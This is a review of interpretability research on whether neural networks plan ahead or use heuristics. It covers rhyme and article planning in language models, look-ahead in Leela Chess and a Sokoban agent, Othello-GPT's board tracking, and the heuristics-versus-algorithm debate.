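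A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" meets both conditions if its representation of "accountant" makes it write "an" instead of "a". Many sentences can't be used to test for both. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning.

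Several earlier studies looked for plans by training probes to predict later words from a model's activations. But a probe can succeed even if the model hasn't planned. If a model is writing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, although continuing the sequence takes no planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the probe may partly infer the later word itself. If the activations record only that the first line of a couplet ended in "fright", a probe could learn to predict "night" before the model had chosen a word.

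### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In a plain-language account of the work, Anthropic says the researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

Instead, the attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features promoted the final word and contributed to the word "like", through features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku dropped the comparison and ended the line with "a powerful habit". This couplet therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

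Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed both candidate words and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it changed the ending only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" made Haiku end its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

That figure measures only the last word. The evidence that Haiku also adapts the rest of the line comes from examples, and they vary. After a first line about moonlight, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to the new word. But a line about a bot named Claude became "who tried to be helpful and green", which hardly leads up to it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku may not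 always plan.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

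The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Without steering, Opus 4.6 wrote exactly the line that Haiku had written. Anthropic had published that line more than a year earlier, so Opus 4.6 may have remembered it. The experiment is still good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the ending, but weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 composed the line by planning.

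### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for simpler plans in five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. In one task, the model had to choose "a" or "an" before a noun it had not yet written. All five usually got "a", the much more common article, right. The two smallest always chose "a", even before words like "accountant". The 4B and 8B models did progressively better, and only the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

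The smaller models sometimes chose the wrong word even when they could work out what should come after it. In a second task, prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" called for "is 1". Models below 14B could work out the number but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model's attribution graphs, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". To test this, the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero in cases the model got right, which made "an" less likely. In cases a model got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, and "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", perhaps because the models choose "a" by default.

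Most of the "accountant" feature's influence on the word "an" passes through the features for choosing an article. The feature might instead have promoted "an" directly, because the two words often appear together, but when the researchers held all other features fixed, leaving only the direct effect, the influence became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that explanation is much less plausible for "is 1", where the models used a similar mechanism.

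Smaller models can also use the upcoming word to choose between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. They trained a classifier to tell from a word's vector whether the word begins with a vowel sound, using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". The classifier was then right about nearly all the exceptions, including "hour" and "university".

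The researchers then trained a map from the model's state just before the article to its state one token later. In late layers, the noun was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. When they changed only the part of the earlier state that corresponds to the coming word's first sound, the models switched articles in 84 to 90% of cases at the best layer.

This seems to conflict with the finding that small Qwen-3 models always choose "a", but the two studies measured different things. Kim and Lee studied how small models choose the article when they succeed, using only sentences in which the model had predicted both the article and the noun correctly. Hanna and Ameisen measured how often models succeed on prompts written to require a particular noun. The models also came from different families or generations. Kim and Lee tested backward planning more directly than forward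 planning, because they measured the effect of steering on the article but not on the noun.

### Rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14B model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its rhyming circuit seemed to operate mostly late in the second line. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line and copy forward features for the "-ayed" sound, which eventually led it to write "laid".

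To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and activated those for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly good given that they often fail to rhyme even without this intervention.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, then had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering didn't seem to lead up to it any better than the original words did.

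Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over many first lines with each rhyme and calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines).

They added this vector at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without steering.

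They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for its last word. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. For example, after a line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain". Someone who sees only "enduring sun and" might well guess "rain" without knowing that the line has to rhyme. All the models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and they did about as well with the new rhyme in steered lines as with the original rhyme in ordinary ones. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism".

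Hanna and Ameisen's test of backward planning kept the first line and the steering, so the model could get the new rhyme from them even if the second line fitted it badly. Maar and colleagues removed both, which makes their test better at detecting small changes in the second line itself.

But those changes may involve only a few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line, and these mostly affected the choice of words near its end. In the 14B Qwen-3 model, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promoted "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". Both studies are consistent with models setting up a rhyme over a short phrase, but neither shows open models routinely building a whole line around a chosen word, as Haiku did with "rabbit".

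### A plan at the line break

Steering the last word of the first line has another weakness as evidence of planning. It may only change the model's record of how that line ended. A model that improvises, looking back for the rhyme when it needs one, would then produce the new rhyme too. An effect from steering at the line break is more informative, because the line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier tokens.

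*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions in 14 open models. Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one line into the other at a single token, in all layers at once. The table shows the share of second lines that switched to the new rhyme in six of the models.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
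|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break. In its early layers, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme, but from around layer 30 the line break did. Five attention heads carried about 90% of the effect of replacing the line break's entire activation at the best layer. Maar and colleagues had also steered this model at the line break, along with Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

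By contrast, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of all three families, although two of those models hardly used the information there.

The patching results come from only five pairs of lines per model, but the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the others is too large to be due to chance. The experiment measured only the final rhyme, so it shows where the models store the information but not whether they use it to choose the words leading up to the rhyme.

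### Small models that improvise

Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (August 2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues searched for a plan behind this line and found none. To count as part of a plan, a feature had to promote a later word. Suppressing the feature early also had to change the next token, change at least one token between that and the later word, and remove the later word. Features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote it, when information about sound combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab".

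The same model did seem to plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python problems that its instruction-tuned version had solved. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, while the other 36 fitted neither description clearly. One problem required sorting pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1. Features for "1" were already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

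Planning did not guarantee a right answer. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both a correct formula and a wrong one, and used the wrong one. Suppressing the features for the wrong formula led it to the right answer.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) tested whether Haiku's result at the line break extends to four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Injecting a word's features at the line break in Gemma 2 2B usually made the word appear immediately. With one set of features, "around" opened 703 of 720 lines. But the rhyme stayed the same, as in "Around the town, she went about", in a poem that needed a rhyme with "about".

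He then stopped using the features and patched the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, between poems that differed only in the word setting the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 of 1,260 without. That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed between the poems, so the model had some record of the word there, but it made little or no use of it in choosing the rhyme.

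### What size and tools can explain

Within a family, larger models usually show more evidence of planning. Larger Qwen-3 models were better at choosing "an", and Gemma-3 began using the line break between 12 and 27 billion weights. But Llama-3.1-70B hardly used the line break despite being much larger than Gemma-3-27B, so design or training must matter too. Instruction tuning may be one such factor, since Maar and colleagues found that it tended to strengthen planning.

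Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they find easier ways to reduce their errors. Ordinary training may also put little pressure on them to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it still sees the correct "an" when it predicts the next word, so the mistake does not affect the rest of the sentence. When a model trains on its own writing, as in some reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its mistakes. Planning should then be more useful, but Hanna and Ameisen do not test this.

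Differences in tools make some of the negative results hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's planned words by tracing back from a finished line, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Jacopin's transcoders were much smaller, and he looked for features that directly promote rhyming words, which could miss a more abstract plan. In one of his tests, injecting a different feature raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times, so a failed attempt to steer with one feature is weak evidence that a model has no plan.

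Jacopin's patching experiment is better evidence because it does not depend on finding the right feature. It makes a plan at the line break unlikely in Gemma 2 2B, at least for the poems he tested. The model could still use rhyme information stored at the last word of the previous line, where Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tried.

The claim that planning is universal and the finding that Gemma-2-2B improvises conflict less than they seem to. Small open models carry information about a rhyme forward and often prepare for it a little, but there is no good evidence that they choose a particular word at the line break and then write the line to end with it. Haiku did this in some poems, but researchers outside Anthropic cannot examine its activations, and these experiments do not show how often newer commercial models plan this way.

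### One ability or several?

Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning abilities they found as piecemeal. The circuits are similar in outline, with a feature for the planned word activating others that adjust the text before it. The 14B Qwen-3 model can plan this way when choosing "an" but does little of it when writing couplets. Maar and colleagues also found different circuits for different tasks. The two attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model chooses an article before answering a question.

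Within a task, these circuits can be quite general. Haiku wrote lines ending in "green" even though the word came from another poem and didn't fit the rhyme. Kim and Lee gave their models made-up tokens whose vectors differed only in the part that represents the first sound, and the models' preference between "a" and "an" shifted to match. The models could not have memorised the right article for these tokens, because the tokens never appeared in training.

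A general ability to plan would also have to carry over to other tasks. Hanna and Ameisen came close to testing this when they took features that promote particular words in couplets and activated them while the models continued simple stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But few outputs were coherent while also containing the word and preparing for it, and the results depended heavily on how strongly the features were activated.

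On this evidence, the open models learned several planning skills separately, and success at one doesn't reliably predict success at the others. The skills may share features for planned words, since these are mostly the same features that represent those words in ordinary text. But the models seem to lack a general procedure for taking any such word as a goal and working out how to prepare for it. The rhyme experiments test only couplets, so they can't show whether Haiku or Opus 4.6 has such a procedure.

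## Do game-playing networks look ahead and track the board?

Board games are a clearer test of planning than rhymes, because the rules determine the result of each move and the best continuation is often known. A network might choose good moves by look-ahead, which means representing future moves and using them to choose the current one. It might instead rely on heuristics about the current position, such as that attacking two pieces at once with a knight is usually good. Researchers have tested for look-ahead in chess and in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. In Othello, they have mainly asked whether and how a network given only lists of moves tracks the board.

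### Chess puzzles that a weaker network gets wrong

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, plays by combining its network with a separate search program that tries many lines of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square.

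They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both players. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A simple heuristic based on material would reject the knight move because it gives away a piece.

To find puzzles that such heuristics should miss, the researchers dropped every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also dropped those that Leela itself got wrong, since there was no reason to expect the network to represent the best line there. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

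They also used the weaker network to set up activation patching. For each puzzle, they tried many small changes to the board, such as removing one piece. They kept a change if it strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Patching between the two versions of the board should then pick out mechanisms that Leela has and the weaker network lacks.

### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

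Jenner and colleagues measured effects by the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, patching the square where White's follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they patched the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the one where the present move lands. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 37%.

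The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the present move lands, which is from h4 to g6 in the example. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only this pair's weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

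Other heads attend to the squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers blocked the heads for the type of piece that makes the follow-up move from reading the square where that piece lands. This lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The heads probably help work out what the piece could do next from that square.

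A probe could also read the follow-up move itself from the network's activations. It compared the activations at the current move's landing square with those at every other square, much as an attention head compares queries with keys. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, versus 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

The patching and ablation results make it unlikely that the probe only picked up information the network never uses. Together, these results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions. They do not show how often it does so in ordinary ones, because the final set contained only about 2.5% of the original puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, and they could not describe its full algorithm.

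### Longer lines and different kinds of position

A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, May 2025), found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves. For the seventh move, their accuracy was low but still better than on an untrained network.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the squares in one line of play often made the network favour the other. This sometimes happened even when the disrupted square belonged to the follow-up rather than the first move. The network therefore seems to represent at least two lines and use both in its decision.

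However, the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the follow-up move lands on a different square, as in the knight example. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect, although several heads may contribute together. The layer-12 head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in other lines.

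The head works more generally within its preferred pattern, and seems to function the same way whether the pattern covers the first three moves of a line or occurs later, for example from the third move to the fifth.

Cruz could not determine whether the look-ahead was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network that uses patterns in future moves is doing more than applying a heuristic to the current position. But a general procedure should not need different heads for checkmates and other lines. The results fit better with several specialised look-ahead mechanisms, each useful for certain kinds of line. Cruz suggests changing the rules of chess slightly to see whether the look-ahead still works.

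### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network may also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move it favoured after each layer. Leela's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, rose from 351 at the input to 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the full network. In one puzzle, early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The full network found the right move, a knight sacrifice.

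In many other puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner's criteria for difficult positions, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They included a puzzle only if the network could follow the rest of the winning line once given the first move. Nearly half of these lines end in checkmate.

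The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these positions. When the researchers repeated Jenner's three tests, they found similar patterns but somewhat smaller effects. A probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, the network gave the right move a probability of 5.8%, and removing the single attention weight in layer 12 reduced this to 1.0%.

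In some forgotten puzzles, patching showed look-ahead and the right move was still the network's top choice one layer before the end. Removing the same attention weight displaced the right move in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore helped find solutions that the network later dropped, although other mechanisms often supported them too.

The network usually replaced these solutions with safer moves. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Most of the change happened in the final MLP. Yet the network has a separate output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the puzzles this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

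To measure the preference for safety, Sandmann and colleagues used scores for king safety and threats from an older version of the chess program Stockfish. For each layer, they calculated

preference = Σ (probability of a move × change in the score after that move).

Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that adds 20 points for king safety and 30% to one that loses 10 points. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, but later layers increasingly favoured safe ones.

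The researchers then changed the network's activations at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

More aggressive play, which chess puzzles tend to reward, probably explains part of this improvement, because in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, and this higher rate suggests that steering also brought back solutions the network had already found, unless those puzzles were simply easier. With steering, the network solved 519 more puzzles but got 129 wrong that it had previously solved.

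Leela's network is trained to match the moves its search program favours, but this target does not explain the mistakes. When the researchers ran the search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average. They think these positions probably never came up in training, and that the network learned to prefer safe play, which was sensible in the games it did see. With enough search, the complete engine finds the solutions again.

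A heuristic can therefore determine a network's answer even when the network also contains an algorithm. Anyone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have expected the network to solve these 8,648 puzzles, and might have concluded from its answers alone that it could not look ahead. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but they did the causal experiments on only one and do not know exactly how that network implements the preference for safety.

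### Planning in Sokoban

Leela's network has only 15 layers to compute a move. A recurrent network can run the same layers repeatedly, carrying its activations forward, so it can use more computation to plan. Researchers have studied such networks in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned Sokoban from rewards, without a built-in model of how the game works. The network runs three rounds of calculation before each move. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose what to do.

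Researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Each probe used only the network's activations for that square, but it did far better than a probe given the square itself as input. The researchers drew the predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with flaws such as a missing arrow. The network extended these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. It also replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could make the agent carry out a different plan by changing the one inside the network.

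In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained part of how such a network plans. The network has sets of activations, called channels, with one value for each square. Some channels represent a direction. For example, a high value for a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push any box on that square to the right.

The network's weights encode that a push to the right moves the box one square to the right, so they can extend a path from one square to the next. At obstacles, the network uses a form of backtracking. It puts negative values in the channels that represent the path, and these values spread back along the path and remove its last few steps, which lets another route develop.

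This mechanism is closer to a general algorithm than anything researchers have described in Leela. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every square and can use the same rule to extend a path anywhere on the board. That probably helps explain an earlier result in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, where Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) extended a trained network to puzzles much larger than those in its training.

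Extra thinking time helps these networks. In the 2024 study, the plan predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and it became longer and better during the first few steps of a level. The agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to calculate, and training encouraged this. Bush and colleagues found that the ability to benefit from extra time emerged in training together with the internal plans. This timing makes planning the likely explanation for the benefit, though extra time could also improve play for other reasons.

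### A board learned from lists of moves

Leela and the Sokoban agent receive the current board, but Othello-GPT, the small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from game transcripts, receives only the moves. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns each disc.

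In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they withheld one opening move from training, as described earlier, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The network therefore seemed to represent the board in a complicated way.

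*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler representation, in which the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for this were up to 99.6% accurate. The earlier linear probes had failed because the players take turns, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

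Both teams showed that this record affects the network's predictions. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, down from 2.68 before the change. The method worked at least as well for boards that cannot occur in a legal game, which would be hard to explain if the network had memorised positions. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer.

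Other language models learn to track the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models of various designs. The models reached error rates below 0.1% with the full set of random games, and their internal representations were also very similar after a suitable change of coordinates.

When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to about 3 to 6%. Yuan and Søgaard interpret this as difficulty with longer-term planning. The reason is unclear, though, because a model that produces one move at a time does much the same task at each step. Predicting moves in random games also doesn't require looking ahead for good ones.

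### A local rule in Othello-GPT

A person could replay the game and update the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this in a single pass, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It seems instead to use many local rules in parallel.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study of one neuron in the network's second layer, gives an example:

If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player.

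A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares form a line running inwards from it. A disc on A4 often traps discs along this line, so the rule is often right. But the move may instead trap discs along the edge or on a diagonal.

In 13 of the 50 games in the case study, B4 or C4 did not belong to the player who had just moved to A4. In six of these games, at least one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron did not fire. The study traced part of this to an earlier neuron that suppresses the rule when B4 is empty. In the other seven games, the neuron fired even though the rule was wrong, and the network took longer to reach the right answer.

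This heuristic is only one of many influences. In the game that the study analysed most closely, it accounted for 20 to 25% of the change in the network's record of C4 between the first two layers.

### How much do local rules explain?

Earlier research had also found neurons that detect when particular lines of discs make a move legal. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron fires from the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

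To test the rules, the researchers chose a square and a line that can make a move there legal, then removed the neurons that their trees linked to that line. They compared positions where this line made the move legal with positions where a different line did. The table shows the results for the 48 squares outside the centre of the board.

| Effect on the move's probability | Legal through the chosen line | Legal through another line |
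|---|---|---|
| Average fall, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons clearly have some of the specific effects that the trees predict. But the affected move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must also contribute. Accuracy on legal moves hardly changed, although this is a weak test because the affected move often still ranked above the illegal ones.

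Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found evidence against local rules at an earlier stage, when the network works out which discs a move flips. Some neurons seemed to detect when a move would flip discs along a particular line. Maar matched neurons to many such rules, then kept the activations of the neurons whose rules applied and replaced all other neurons' activations with their averages. If the matched neurons were enough, the network should still have flipped the right discs. But it did no better than when all the neurons were averaged, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active.

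Maar calls this "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons implement interpretable rules. The test covered only one set of rules, and Maar warns that the code may have contained a bug.

Maar also proposed that attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves. They give more weight to recent moves and to moves on which the disc changed colour. This works roughly like a weighted average, and it can correct mistakes the network made about earlier boards. A simplified version of the mechanism matched the colours indicated by the real attention layers 82% of the time.

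These findings do not necessarily conflict. The neurons that Singh and colleagues could describe best are mainly in layers 5 and 6, where the network uses the board to find legal moves. Maar studied how the network works out the board. There is therefore good evidence that the network uses local rules to find legal moves, but less evidence that it tracks the board mainly through such rules.

The network may also use different methods at different stages of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finishes working out the state of the board. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Changing the network's record of the board still changes its predictions at this stage, which suggests that several circuits operate together.

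Local rules can also be part of an exact method. A typical program for finding legal moves checks each empty square in every direction, one after another. A network could do all these checks at once, using different neurons for different squares. It would then look like a collection of separate rules, even if together they covered every case. Some of the neurons that detect legal moves may work this way, but the A4 rule does not, because it is sometimes wrong and the network needs other evidence to correct it.

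## Can looking inside a network settle which kind of method it uses?

Researchers have described addition in language models both as a bag of heuristics and as an algorithm that represents numbers on a helix. Othello-GPT's many local rules might together make up an exact method. Better experiments may settle some of these cases, but in others both descriptions may be true of the same network.

### A claim that fits every network

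In a strong version of the heuristics view, proposed in 2024, networks contain nothing but heuristics. Here, a heuristic is any simple function learned from training data, such as a lookup or a yes-or-no test. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. This view is broader than a bag of heuristics because the heuristics need not act independently.

Critics object that the hypothesis predicts nothing, because any computation can be broken down into simple functions if there is no limit on their number. Even column addition would fit the hypothesis, since it consists of a hundred remembered digit sums and a rule for carrying.

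A debate about ciphers shows how hard the heuristics hypothesis is to refute. GPT-4 can decode messages in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It is especially good at shifts of 13, the most common kind, which suggests a specialised heuristic. But it also does better with small shifts than large ones, which some researchers take as evidence of step-by-step reasoning. A supporter of the hypothesis can reply that the model has a heuristic for moving a letter one place and can apply it only a limited number of times.

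Supporters accept that some versions of the hypothesis can't be refuted, but they say its main claim, that people will be able to understand the heuristics, could be. That claim doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis. A logic gate is easy to understand, but knowing what every gate does explains little about how a computer works. Supporters answer that researchers may only need to understand a few heuristics at a time, and that automated tools can help. One critic suggested adding limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others. This would make the hypothesis testable, but supporters preferred to wait for more experiments.

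The objection applies to the general claim but not to narrower ones. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, predicted which neurons would matter for a particular sum, and their ablations could have shown that the prediction was wrong.

### Many rules or one procedure

A network can look like many rules at the level of neurons and like one procedure at the level of representations. In the network that adds modulo 113, for example, someone who plotted the neurons one at a time could write a long list of rules about when each one fires. They would see the formula that connects these rules only by viewing the numbers as points on circles.

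Electronic adders are a precise example. In binary column addition, a carry may have to travel through many columns. A parallel adder saves time by working out all the carries at once. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the digits in column j, counting from the right, then

column i receives a carry if, for some j < i, aⱼ = bⱼ = 1 and every column between j and i contains at least one 1.

In 0011 + 0101 (3 + 5), the rightmost column contains two 1s and the next two columns contain one each. A carry therefore reaches the fourth column, and the answer is 1000, or 8.

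The adder has a separate detector for every pair of columns i and j, which makes n(n + 1)/2 detectors for n-digit numbers, or 2,080 for 64 digits. Someone who examined a single detector would see only a narrow rule about a few columns, but together the detectors find every carry correctly.

### When a list of rules counts as an algorithm

Complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations need, offers a way to decide when such a list is an algorithm. A circuit like this adder accepts inputs of only one size, so longer numbers need a different circuit. Theorists call a set with one circuit for each input size a circuit family. Without restrictions on the family, its circuits could have nothing in common, and each could have its answers built in. Such a family could even solve problems that no single program can.

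Theorists therefore call a family of circuits uniform if one program can write out the circuit for every input size. The parallel adders are uniform because the rule above generates all their detectors. By this standard, a long list of rules counts as an algorithm if a short description generates it for every input size.

The Clock algorithm does well by this standard, because the same formula describes networks trained on different moduli. If Othello-GPT has a version of the A4 rule for every square and direction, a short description would generate the whole list, although uniform rules can still give wrong answers.

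Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses a similar standard that allows for degrees. He counts a pattern as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts cases much better than chance. He argues that networks often capture real patterns, but that their competence tends to be spread over fragments, each reliable only locally. If he is right, many networks fall between a bag of heuristics and a general algorithm.

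### What the usual methods miss

Nikankin and colleagues could match neurons only to kinds of rules that someone had already noticed, and their list did not include waves. Simple rules are also easier to recognise than complicated ones, so the published findings probably overstate how much of a network consists of simple rules.

Many studies examine only inputs that the network gets right. This makes it easier to find the parts that produce right answers, but it hides conflicts between methods. In Leela, for example, researchers found the overridden solutions by studying puzzles that the network got wrong. Studying only short inputs causes a similar problem, because a model may not add longer numbers the way it adds numbers that fit in one token.

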